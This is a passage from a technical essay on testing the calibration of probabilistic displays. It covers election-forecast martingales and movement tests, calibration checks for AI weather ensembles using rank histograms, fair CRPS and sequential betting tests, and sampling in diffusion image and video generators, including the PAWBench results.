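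Gelman and colleagues point out that poll averages are not martingales, so their movement can be predictable. In July 1988, a well-informed political scientist could expect the polls to move toward George H. W. Bush, and a forecast of the November result should already have included that shift. A partial vote count can also drift predictably. In Pennsylvania in 2020, officials reported many Democratic-leaning mail ballots late, so the count moved toward Joe Biden. Cai and colleagues describe how people cited this movement as evidence of fraud, although it resulted from the order in which ballots were counted.

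### How much movement a correct forecast can have

The martingale property constrains the direction of movement. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used it to constrain the amount. They measure the movement of a belief by adding up its squared changes, and its uncertainty by p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that no forecast can remove. If the belief goes from p to p′ in one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

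(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

p is known before the step, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − p′ zero. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, as does its sum over any number of steps, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Once the result is in, the probability is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains. A forecast that starts at p therefore has an expected total movement of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a start at 50%. This holds in the three-county example. If the first two counties go the same way, the forecast moves 25 points twice, for a total of 0.125. If they split, it moves 25 points, returns to 50%, and then jumps to 0 or 100%, for a total of 0.375. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.25.

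*Excess movement* is how much a sequence of beliefs moves beyond what its reduction in uncertainty justifies. Because of the factor (2p − 1), it measures how strongly beliefs tend to drift back toward 50%. An overconfident forecaster shows this drift because later evidence keeps pulling the forecast back. The factor is zero at 50%, so the test cannot detect a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75%, even though that violates the martingale property.

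A big swing alone is weak evidence of excess movement. The 2016 needle started at 85%, so its expected total movement was 0.13. One jump from 85% to 5% would contribute 0.64, but the same fall in sixteen equal steps would contribute only 0.04. If a correct needle starts the underdog at 15%, it can reach 95% for the underdog on at most 0.15/0.95, or 16%, of nights. This is because the underdog wins on 95% of the nights when the needle reaches that level, but on only 15% of all nights.

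Augenblick and Rabin also derive limits for a single forecast. If a correct forecast starts at 50%, its total movement has at most a 5% probability of exceeding 5, because a higher probability would push the average total above 0.25. A bound on the variance lowers the threshold from 5 to 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is close to 1.31. No such limit exists for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe in the 100 days of the campaign, and he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. A correct forecast rises slightly each day without a gaffe, and if he wins, its total movement is less than 0.003.

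The average over many forecasts is more informative than a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. An algorithm's win probabilities during baseball games moved slightly too little. In sports betting markets, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

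Opposite errors can cancel out and produce an average of zero. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied more than 20,000 sporting events and found that market beliefs generally moved too much early on and too little near the end. Stock-index options followed a similar pattern. They attribute this pattern to people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence, which they also observed in a laboratory experiment. A tester of a live forecast should therefore check the early and late parts of a run separately.

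### What samples do to the test

Suppose the belief stays at 50%, but each refresh of the display shows a new sample from it, coded 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other. The label changes with probability one half at each refresh, and each change counts as a squared movement of 1, so ten refreshes produce an expected movement of 5.0 without any new information. A correct posterior that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 over the whole forecast, a twentieth as much.

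At any other belief, the expected movement is 2p(1 − p) per refresh. Augenblick and Rabin show more generally that independent noise adds twice its variance to the expected movement at every step, so a tester has to separate noise in the display from real changes in belief. Fresh samples at 50% are easy to detect because the noise is so large. Ten refreshes contain at least three changes of label 95% of the time, which is enough to exceed the 2.69 limit.

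The test can miss a committed sample, where the system draws one candidate at the start and displays that name all night. The display never moves, and if the name is read as a probability of 1, there is no uncertainty to remove. Both sides of the identity are therefore zero, as they would be for a system that had excellent reasons to be certain.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend adding the true outcome to the end of the sequence. A committed sample drawn at 50% is wrong half the time, and adding the outcome to a wrong one produces a final jump of 1, which should never happen after a display has shown certainty. The jump comes too late for an overseer who had to act during the run. Restarting the system so that it has to draw again, as with the faulty machine, can expose the problem earlier.

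The movement test can miss a poor display even when the outcome is included. A forecaster who ignores all the returns and stays at 50% until the race is over makes a single jump of one half, for a total squared movement of exactly 0.25. That record passes the test because it is correct for somebody who has received no evidence. To show that the forecaster missed available information, a tester needs a score that compares the forecast with a better one.

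### The dispute over the 2016 forecasts

During the last five months of the 2016 campaign, Clinton's chance of winning on the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight ranged from 55% to 85%. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that that year's forecasts moved far too much given how uncertain the forecasters themselves said the election was. He treated each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the candidate wins. If the price tends to return toward 50% after rising, a trader can sell to the forecaster at the high price, buy back at the lower one, and profit on average.

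Taleb also claimed that greater uncertainty about the final vote should keep the price near 50% and make it vary less. In his model, when uncertainty is high, a candidate expected to get 53% of the vote has a chance of winning not far above 53%, whereas forecasters might put that chance at 98%.

Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepted the first half of this claim and disproved the second. For any given lead, more volatility moves the probability closer to 50%. But more volatility also produces larger leads during the campaign, and the two effects cancel. Clayton's counterexample is a race that starts level and follows a random walk. Halfway through, the correct probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the volatility. This is consistent with the movement identity. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the expected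 movement in the first half is 0.083, which leaves two thirds of the total of 0.25 for the second half.

Clayton also showed that any forecaster who consistently computes the probability of a win from the information available so far satisfies the martingale property. A trader could then make a profit without risk, which is arbitrage in the strict sense, only if the forecaster had treated a possible event as impossible or an impossible event as possible. A trader with better judgment might still make money, but only by taking a risk.

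The proof settles the mathematical question, but it assumes that the forecaster updates consistently. Gelman and colleagues, two of whom worked on The Economist's 2020 forecast, doubted that real forecasts did. They described FiveThirtyEight's 2020 procedure as not Bayesian at all. The Economist's model used current economic conditions without allowing for how those might change by November. Gelman and colleagues expected neither forecast to be a martingale and considered this a flaw. They cited Taleb for the milder point that large changes in a forecast probability should be unlikely, and added that a model can allow for large shifts in opinion if it starts closer to 50%.

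FiveThirtyEight's range of 55% to 85% is poor evidence of such a flaw. A single jump across the whole range contributes 0.09. A forecast that started at 70% would need 28 such jumps before a tester could reject it at the 5% level using Augenblick and Rabin's variance bound. That bound is conservative, but slower changes contribute even less. Gelman and colleagues calculate that lowering Biden's expected vote in 2020 from 54% to 53.5% would have cut his chance of winning from 87.5% to about 82%. Around seventy moves of that size would use up a budget of 0.25.

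Taleb's underlying worry, that forecasters understated their uncertainty, can be tested without an option-pricing formula. In the same example, suppose the forecaster assumes a standard deviation of 2 points for the vote when it is really 3. The display shows 87.5%, but the true chance is about 78%. If the forecast then stays at 87.5% until the result, its expected movement is 0.18, instead of the 0.11 expected if 87.5% were correct. This gap would show up over a long series of elections, but one campaign is far too short to reveal it.

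### How little one election can prove

Trump's victory was strong evidence against the forecasters who, according to Taleb, had put his chance as low as 0.1%. It was weak evidence against a needle that started with his chance at 15%, since events with that probability happen about one time in seven. A single result also does little to distinguish a 15% forecast from a 30% one, because the upset is only twice as likely under the second.

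Even ten elections are too few to check calibration precisely. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each with a forecast probability of 70%. The standard error of the success rate is about 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine successes is compatible with calibration. Checking 95% intervals takes even longer, since a calibrated forecaster should miss only one presidential election in 80 years. Adding the fifty states gives 500 results over ten elections, but errors in different states tend to go in the same direction, so these results contain much less information than 500 independent events would.

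The movement test has the same limitation. Augenblick and Rabin advise against relying on its usual statistical approximation until the total movement across all forecasts reaches 3. Forecasts that start at 50% contribute 0.25 each on average, so reaching 3 takes about twelve elections, or 48 years of presidential contests. Forecasts that start at 85% contribute about half as much. Checking the probability every minute instead of every day does not help, because the expected total stays the same.

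Forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner, so the vote shares can tell us more about a forecast's accuracy than the winner alone. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, a 2024 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, makes this point in reply to Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who had assessed forecasts by whether they picked the winner. If a forecast gives a candidate 54% of the vote with a standard deviation of 2 points, a result of 60% is a serious miss even though the forecast named the right winner.

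### Samples that viewers can learn to read

Animated samples may still be a good idea, even though the needle was unpopular. In 2015 Hullman, Resnick and Adar proposed *hypothetical outcome plots*, which show random draws from a distribution one after another. If each draw gives two candidates' vote shares, a viewer can estimate a candidate's chance of winning by counting how often that candidate is ahead. The 2016 needle was unsuited to this counting because it showed only the middle half of the outcomes and moved smoothly between positions.

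Gelman and colleagues review controlled experiments on displays that show probabilities as frequencies, such as animated draws from a distribution and charts that represent it with 20, 50 or 100 dots. In several experiments, untrained people who saw these displays estimated probabilities more accurately than those who saw error bars or static density curves, and in some they also made better decisions.

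Counting is still a rough method. After 20 independent draws of an event with an 80% chance, the share a viewer counts is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so 20 draws cannot reliably separate 75% from 85%. The viewer also has to know to count. In a 2020 experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman, fewer than 20% of the people who saw hypothetical outcome plots worked out how to read them properly. Many people shown such displays instead judge the distance between the two averages, which is a poor guide to how often the order would reverse.

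## AI weather ensembles: checking a display made of samples

Weather services have shown their uncertainty as sets of samples for about three decades. An *ensemble forecast* is a set of possible futures, called members, each of which forecasters intend as a sample from the posterior over the coming weather. If heavy rain occurs in a town in 10 of 50 members, the forecast probability of heavy rain is 20%. The software usually stores no formula for this distribution, so a tester has only the members and the weather that followed.

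A set of samples can show distinct possible outcomes that an average would hide. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) plot forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in which the ensemble members split into separate clusters. Averaging such positions can place the storm where no member does, and a single member doesn't show the other paths.

### How current systems draw their members

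Forecasters traditionally make an ensemble by running a physics simulation 20 to 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The best-known example is ENS, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Training on squared error rewards averages, so most early AI weather models produced a single, blurred forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Newer models use random numbers to produce many distinct forecasts.

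GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a plausible weather map through repeated small corrections. It then uses that map to produce the next one, 12 hours later, and continues up to 15 days ahead. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report that the model beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 forecasting targets.

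Each ensemble member is a committed sample, because every map builds on the ones before it. In the faulty-machine example, commitment caused errors because later readings also contained evidence about the earlier state. No readings arrive while a weather model computes a forecast, so if each step samples from the right distribution, the whole sequence of maps is a correct sample. When new observations come in, the system starts a new ensemble.

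*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a faster DeepMind model that is the basis of WeatherNext 2. FGN needs one pass through the network for each six-hour step. A list of 32 random numbers adjusts the network's internal settings, and each new list gives a different map of about 87 million values. Four separately trained networks each supply a quarter of the ensemble members, to reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

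ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses a related method. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes the ensemble's members as exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The second version, introduced in May 2026, runs 50 members from varied starting conditions and one from the unaltered ones.

WeatherNext 3 followed on 3 September 2026, and Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use it. According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the model issues 64 members every hour and uses two networks instead of four. To replace the lost variety, it randomly switches off parts of the network, with a different choice for each member. During training, all members share the same choice, so the model has to learn the right spread without this variation. A model makes smaller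 errors on its training data than on new weather, so an ensemble tuned to the training errors will be too narrow in use. The extra spread at forecast time compensates for this common cause of overconfidence.

### The rank histogram

Suppose an ensemble gives nine temperature forecasts for tomorrow. The next day, a tester ranks the actual temperature among them, from 1 if it was colder than all nine to 10 if it was warmer than all nine. If the actual temperature and the forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, the actual temperature is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. A bar chart of the ranks over many days, called a *rank histogram*, should then be flat, with about 10% of days in each bar.

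The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what is wrong. The figures below assume bell-shaped distributions.

| Ensemble of nine | Truth below all members | Truth among them | Truth above all members | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% | flat |
| Half the correct spread (overconfident) | 24% | 52% | 24% | U |
| Twice the correct spread (underconfident) | 2% | 95% | 2% | dome |
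| Correct spread, but one standard deviation too low (biased) | 2% | 64% | 34% | slope |

Nine copies of one best guess would put every outcome in the two end bars.

A U-shaped histogram usually means the members are too close together, but *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes a case where widening the spread is the wrong fix. Suppose the predictable part of the temperature varies by 4 degrees around normal, the unpredictable part varies by 1 degree, and a model exaggerates every departure from normal by 50%. Its members then have a spread of 1.5 degrees, but their average is off by about 2.2 degrees, so the histogram is U-shaped. Shrinking every departure by a third fully corrects the forecasts and narrows the spread to 1 degree. Widening the spread to 2.2 degrees would also flatten the histogram, but the model would still exaggerate every warm and cold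 spell.

A flat histogram is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good ensemble. In a stable climate, an ensemble drawn from historical records for the time of year, without using current conditions, would also produce a flat histogram, just as the fixed 50% screen was calibrated for the faulty machine.

Ranking requires a single number, but each ensemble member is a set of maps. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) recommend reducing each map to a number with a clear meaning and ranking that. For example, ranking the average wind speed over a region tests whether the ensemble gets the overall level right, while ranking the variance across the map tests whether it gets the differences between places right.

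### Scoring the members as samples

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. For any threshold z, a forecast implies a probability F(z) that the temperature will be at most z, and the Brier score can grade that probability. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds. If the actual temperature is y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

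where 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a forecast that consists of one number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

For an ensemble, F(z) is the share of members at or below z. Suppose the true probability at some threshold is p and the ensemble has m members drawn independently from the true distribution. The share r equals p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The expected Brier penalty for a report r was p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so the ensemble's expected penalty is

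p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/m = p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m).

The factor 1 + 1/m is the same at every threshold, so it also applies to the CRPS. The expected penalty doubles with one member, as shown in the first section for a single sample, and rises by 10% with ten members and 2% with fifty. A ten-member ensemble therefore scores about 8% worse than a fifty-member ensemble even if both draw from the right distribution.

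*Fair scores*, which the statistician Christopher Ferro developed, remove this handicap by judging the members as samples instead of treating them as the whole distribution. The ordinary CRPS of an ensemble can also be written as

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum covers all pairs of members. The first term measures distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. The second sum includes each member paired with itself, at distance zero, which makes the credit too small. The fair version divides by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². If D is the average distance between two independent draws from the true distribution, an ideal ensemble has an expected fair score of D − D/2 = D/2, whatever its size. The score needs at least two members, since a single sample contains no information about spread.

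This correction matters most in training, where Alet and colleagues use only two members at a time. Suppose a model draws two members from a correctly centered bell curve and can adjust only the width. The ordinary score is lowest on average when the width is 38% of the correct value, while the fair score is lowest on average at the correct width. Because the ordinary score treats the few samples as the whole distribution, it trains the model to show something closer to a best guess. With one member, the ordinary score is the absolute error, so the model would learn to give the median every time.

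If every member but one matches the truth exactly, the last can take any value without changing the fair score. ECMWF therefore trained its model on an "almost fair" version, which *AIFS-CRPS* describes as avoiding this kind of problem while removing most of the bias from ensemble size. The fair score also assumes that members are independent. FGN breaks this assumption by taking exactly 14 of its 56 members from each network, so Alet and colleagues used the ordinary score to compare it with GenCast and gave both models 56 members.

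Both versions are usually computed separately for each place and time, so a model can score well even if its members don't look like real weather. Rasp and colleagues found hexagonal patterns in WeatherNext 3's rain maps that match the model's internal grid. Temperatures in its station forecasts also jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. Medians and other quantiles of the ensemble were largely free of these faults. The forecast chance of rain at one place can therefore be reliable even if no single member is realistic.

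### Calibration results for 2025 and 2026

The *spread-skill ratio*, a common summary of calibration, divides the spread of the ensemble members by the typical error of their average. It should be close to 1 after a small correction for the number of members, and a lower value indicates overconfidence. In tests on weather from 2023, Alet and colleagues found ratios very close to 1 for FGN at all lead times up to 15 days. GenCast was slightly less well calibrated over the first five to seven days.

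*Xaurora* (2026) warns that a global ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the spread matches the error locally. An ensemble could be too narrow around storms and too wide elsewhere.

Rank histograms also look good on average. In *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025), an AI ensemble's histograms were U-shaped six hours ahead but flattened by days 10 to 15, much as ENS's did. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports nearly flat histograms for another AI ensemble. At day 10, the two end bars together held 4.6% to 5.2% of outcomes, depending on the variable, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

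Tropical cyclones are harder. Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN, GenCast and ENS on storms from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual position than ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But the rank histograms of both AI models showed calibration errors, and both models tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Counting the members with destructive winds would therefore tend to give too low a probability, even with the model that was best at locating the storm. The comparison covered only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't measure how often the models predict storms that never appear.

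Rasp and colleagues found a similar contrast in WeatherNext 3. Its probabilities of at least 1 millimeter of rain in six hours matched observed frequencies better than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were overconfident, and they stayed calibrated for all 15 days. However, the satellite rainfall data used to check the forecasts were also among the model's training targets. WeatherNext 3 was generally more overconfident than WeatherNext 2 about the intensity and size of cyclones, perhaps because the larger model had overfitted the cyclone data.

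Over six weeks in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also had a CRPS about 10% lower than the second version of AIFS ENS for upper-air variables in the first forecast week. The CRPS depends on sharpness as well as calibration, so this result does not show which ensemble is better calibrated.

### Betting against a display

All these evaluations cover fixed periods. An overseer of a live display would prefer to check it daily and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but most standard tests become unreliable when the tester chooses when to stop. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022), early stopping raised the false alarm rate of common tests for comparing two forecasts from the intended 5% to as much as 15%.

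Betting avoids this problem. A tester can play Dawid and Vovk's game against the display, starting with a stake of 1. After each outcome, the stake is multiplied by the tester's probability for that outcome divided by the display's. This ratio is an *e-value*, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the display is calibrated. A tester can't expect to profit from a calibrated display, so a large stake is evidence that the display is miscalibrated. If the display is calibrated, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks (a result called Ville's inequality). Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

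Suppose a display shows 80% every day, and a tester who suspects overconfidence bets on 64%. If the event happens, the tester's stake is multiplied by 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. If it doesn't, the stake is multiplied by 0.36/0.20 = 1.8. If the display is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, so the bet is fair.

Now suppose the event really happens 60% of the time. The average logarithm of the multiplier is

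0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 1.8 = 0.101,

which corresponds to compound growth of about 11% per forecast. The stake typically passes 20 after about 30 forecasts, since ln 20/0.101 = 29.6, although this varies a lot from run to run. The tester doesn't need to know the true rate. Betting on exactly 60% would save only about one forecast.

The direction of the bet matters more. If the event happened 90% of the time, the display would be underconfident and the same bet would lose about 13% per forecast. A shrinking stake is therefore not evidence that a display is calibrated, because the bet may be in the wrong direction. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) deals with this by letting past outcomes determine the next bet.

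They also bet on ranks, which extends the method to ensembles. In a calibrated ensemble of nine members, each rank has a 10% probability. A tester who expects the overconfident pattern in the table would bet 24% on each of the two end ranks and 6.5% on each of the other eight. Each forecast then multiplies the stake by 2.4 if the truth falls outside the range of the members and by 0.65 if it falls within it. If the spread is half what it should be, the stake typically passes 20 after about 16 forecasts.

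### Outcomes that arrive late

This guarantee requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is issued. If a service issues a three-day forecast every day, two earlier forecasts are still unresolved each time it issues a new one. Today's weather is evidence about how the bets on those forecasts will turn out, so the later bets are no longer fair given what the tester has seen. Multiplying the results can then produce a large stake even if the forecasts are calibrated.

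Arnold and colleagues split such forecasts into separate series, here three that start on days 1, 2 and 3 and each take every third day. The tester keeps a separate stake for each series and averages the three. This average is valid on a date fixed in advance, but not if the tester stops the first time it looks high. To allow stopping at that point, the tester can instead average the highest value each stake has reached and raise the threshold by a factor of e × ln h, where h is the number of steps ahead. For three-day forecasts, the threshold rises from 20 to about 60. Each series also receives only a third of the outcomes, so late outcomes make the test much slower.

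*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes the same limit for economic forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Its tests still found periods of poor calibration that tests on the full record often missed, for example during the global financial crisis.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at 22 German weather stations, for temperature, wind gusts and rainfall one to three days ahead. The unprocessed ensemble failed the test very quickly, so most of their study covers forecasts corrected by a statistical model fitted to data up to 2008. These forecasts are smooth distributions instead of sets of members, so the test replaces the rank with the forecast probability of a value below the one observed. The tests ran until March 2014, and the first year was used only to learn how to bet.

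On the island of Helgoland, one-day temperature forecasts were too low, but only from January to June. The stake rose only in those months each year, which pointed to a seasonal fault that the correction had missed. In Mannheim, two-day rainfall forecasts were consistently overconfident, and the stake grew steadily to about 100,000.

The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. These errors canceled out in the histogram, which was nearly flat over the whole period. The stake exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell close to zero because a bet learned from the first period lost money in the second. Someone who looked only at the final results would have found nothing wrong, but the 2011 peak still counts as evidence because the test is anytime-valid.

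The study covered 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, so a few stakes above 20 would be unsurprising even if every forecast were calibrated. A cautious correction for the number of combinations raises the threshold to about 4,000 for one-day forecasts and 7,500 for two-day forecasts, and the peaks for Schwerin and Mannheim are far above both.

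## Diffusion previews and generated video: an average picture or one possible picture

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which, like the weather model GenCast, start from random noise and refine it in many small steps. Some tools show a preview after each step, so the user sees a blur sharpen into the finished image. The finished image is one possible picture, like a member of a weather ensemble. Ideally, an early preview is instead the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the current noise, weighted by their probabilities.

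### How the preview arises

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite processes. The first gradually adds noise to real pictures until only noise is left. The second, which a neural network learns, removes the noise step by step, and coarse structure appears before fine detail. The preview is the estimate of the clean picture that the network's output implies at each step. The software moves the noisy picture part of the way toward this estimate, then repeats the process with less noise.

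Training penalizes the squared error of the network's predictions, which rewards averages, so a perfectly trained network would show the posterior mean. *Tweedie's formula* gives its value. If a noisy picture y is a clean picture x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², then

E[x | y] = y + σ² × (slope of log p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy pictures. The correction moves y toward values that are more common among noisy pictures.

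Suppose a picture has one pixel, which is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability. The noise variance is 1 and the noisy value is 0.2. By Bayes' rule, white is e^0.4, or 1.49, times as likely as black, which gives it a probability of 60%. In this example the slope of log p(y) is tanh(y) − y, so Tweedie's formula gives

0.2 + tanh(0.2) − 0.2 = tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.2.

The preview is therefore a gray slightly lighter than the midpoint, although neither possible picture contains any gray.

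A viewer who knows that the pixel must be black or white can recover the 60% from this gray. This fails for ordinary pictures, because a gray patch may reflect uncertainty or show a gray wall. Even if every pixel must be black or white, two middle-gray pixels could mean that the two always match or always differ.

The gray wall and the uncertain patch respond differently to a small change in the noisy input. In *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) start from a known companion to Tweedie's formula, in which the posterior variance equals the noise variance times the slope of the preview with respect to the noisy value. In the one-pixel example, the posterior variance is 1 − tanh²(0.2), or 0.96. For a pixel that is certainly gray, both the slope and the variance are zero. They derive a version for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and use it to map each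 pixel's uncertainty without retraining the model. The map shows how much each pixel could vary, but not which pixels would change together.

### A preview can sharpen without new evidence

In the one-pixel example, the preview is tanh(y/σ²), where y is the noisy value and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose that after some more steps the noise variance is 0.25 and the noisy value has moved to 0.6. The preview is now 0.98, almost pure white, although the model has received no new information about the pixel. The preview sharpened because the model gradually drew a sample, one of the two possible pictures, so an overseer would be wrong to read the sharpening as growing knowledge.

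If the software adds a little fresh noise at every step, an ideal model that has reached 0.2 will finish with white in 60% of runs, and the previews have the martingale property at each pixel. Lai and colleagues also describe a deterministic version of the process. In that version, any positive value in this example leads to white, yet the preview at 0.2 is the same gray as in the noisy version. The preview correctly describes which clean pictures could have produced such a noisy value, but it is a poor forecast of what this run will produce.

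### Accuracy against realism

The choice between a blurred average and a sharp picture involves a trade-off between accuracy and realism. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves this trade-off for image restoration, the task of recovering a picture from a noisy or low-resolution copy. The paper measures accuracy by the average difference between the restored picture and the original, and realism by how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of real ones.

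One measure of this match is the *total variation distance*, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a picture is equally likely to be real or restored, a judge can identify which it is with a success rate of at most one half plus half this distance. Blau and Michaeli proved that requiring more accuracy can never improve the best achievable realism, and generally makes it worse. The trade-off is steepest at the extremes, so when a method is already very accurate, a small further gain in accuracy greatly reduces the best achievable realism. The trade-off exists for any measure of error.

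For the one-pixel example, averaged over all noisy values, the figures are as follows.

| Picture shown | Mean squared error | Best possible judge tells real from restored |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.45 | 100% of the time |
| Sample | 0.90 | 50% of the time |
| Best guess | 0.63 | 50% of the time |

The sample has twice the error of the mean, as the doubling result implies. The best guess looks as real as the sample, so a realistic picture may be either. This equality depends on the symmetry between black and white. Blau and Michaeli also restored noisy pictures from a collection of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 identical blank images. The blank was by far the most common single picture, and as the noise increased, the best guess was blank more often.

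They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs, and none combined the lowest error with the greatest realism.

Average pictures and sharp frames fail an overseer in different ways. Suppose a ball may roll left or right. The average shows two faint balls, which indicates that something is uncertain but could also be mistaken for a picture of two balls. If there are many possible paths, the average shows only a smear. A sharp frame shows one solid ball on one side, with no sign that it could have gone the other way.

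### PAWBench: the same scene fifty times

Generating the video again from the same starting point can reveal the other possibilities. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven video generators this way in *PAWBench*. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a fixed starting image and a fixed action, such as flicking a coin once. Every generator produced 50 videos, or *rollouts*, of each scenario. A separate AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labeled how each video ended. The researchers set aside videos with an unreadable or unlisted ending, and scored a scenario only if at least 20 of its 50 videos remained.

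Half the scenarios, such as coin tosses, spinners, branching tracks and blind draws, have known probabilities. Their score is the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities, multiplied by 100. A generator whose coin lands heads in 70% of videos scores 20, and one that always shows heads scores 50. The other half, such as a bowling roll or a bottle flip, have known possible outcomes but unknown probabilities. Their score is the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once.

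| Generator | Distance from true probabilities (lower is better) | Scenes scored | Possible outcomes found | Scenes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super I2V | 20.5 | 80% | 55.2% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 48.7% | 92% |
| Wan2.7 | 26.3 | 92% | 50.0% | 96% |
| Wan2.2 | 26.3 | 64% | 63.4% | 92% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 71.7% | 72% |
| LTX-2.5 | 30.2 | 60% | 57.4% | 88% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 50.9% | 84% |
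| Kling 3 Std. | 34.9 | 92% | 52.8% | 88% |
| Veo3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88% | 41.8% | 100% |
| LingBot-Video-MoE | 41.8 | 72% | 58.8% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47.1% | 100% |

The average distance was 31.2. In simulations, a perfect generator averaged 8.3 and stayed below 9.2 in 99% of cases. It would not score zero because 50 draws rarely match the true probabilities exactly. The generators that found the most outcomes were not the ones with the most accurate frequencies. LTX-2.3 found the largest share of outcomes, but it produced enough readable videos in only 6 of the 25 scenes with known probabilities.

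Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Seven people judged each of 1,500 videos, and they agreed with the AI labeler on 81% of the videos where both gave a clear answer. If every disagreement were a labeling error that raised the score, these errors would add at most 19 points. Adding the 8.3 points from chance gives about 27, which is still less than 31.2. This bound is rough because the 1,500 videos came from 29 of the scenes and included some chosen for their difficulty.

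In the four generators tested, generating 100 videos instead of 50 barely changed the distance from the true probabilities, but three of them produced more of the possible outcomes. An outcome missing from 50 videos may therefore be rare for that generator rather than impossible. Pu and colleagues also tried choosing the starting noise so that the videos in a set would differ more from each other, which raised the share of outcomes found by Cosmos 3 Super I2V from 55% to 64%. This method does not change the probabilities for any single video, so it helps an overseer list what might happen more than it helps them estimate the odds.

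The generators also responded poorly to physical changes in a scene. An upright pencil should fall left or right equally often, and one that leans left should always fall left. In Wan2.2's readable videos, the upright pencil fell left 16 times and right 33, and the leaning pencil fell left 27 times and right 19. In another scene, a ball drops through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Adding a sign that suggested an outcome shifted the results of several generators, although a sign cannot affect the ball.

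The mix of outcomes in the training data may be part of the cause. Pu and colleagues trained five versions of Wan2.2 on pencil videos with different shares of left falls. When 80% of the training videos showed left falls, the upright pencil fell left in 48 of 49 readable videos and the leaning one in all 50. When 20% did, the upright pencil fell left in 12 of 37, but the leaning one in only 17 of 34. No version got both scenes right, because more left falls in training produced more left falls in both scenes.

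Writing the desired outcomes into the prompts in the right proportions improved the frequencies, lowering Cosmos 3 Super I2V's distance from 20.5 to 12.8. The four generators tested this way produced the requested outcome only 38% to 58% of the time. The method also requires knowing the probabilities in advance, so the resulting videos can't be used to estimate them.

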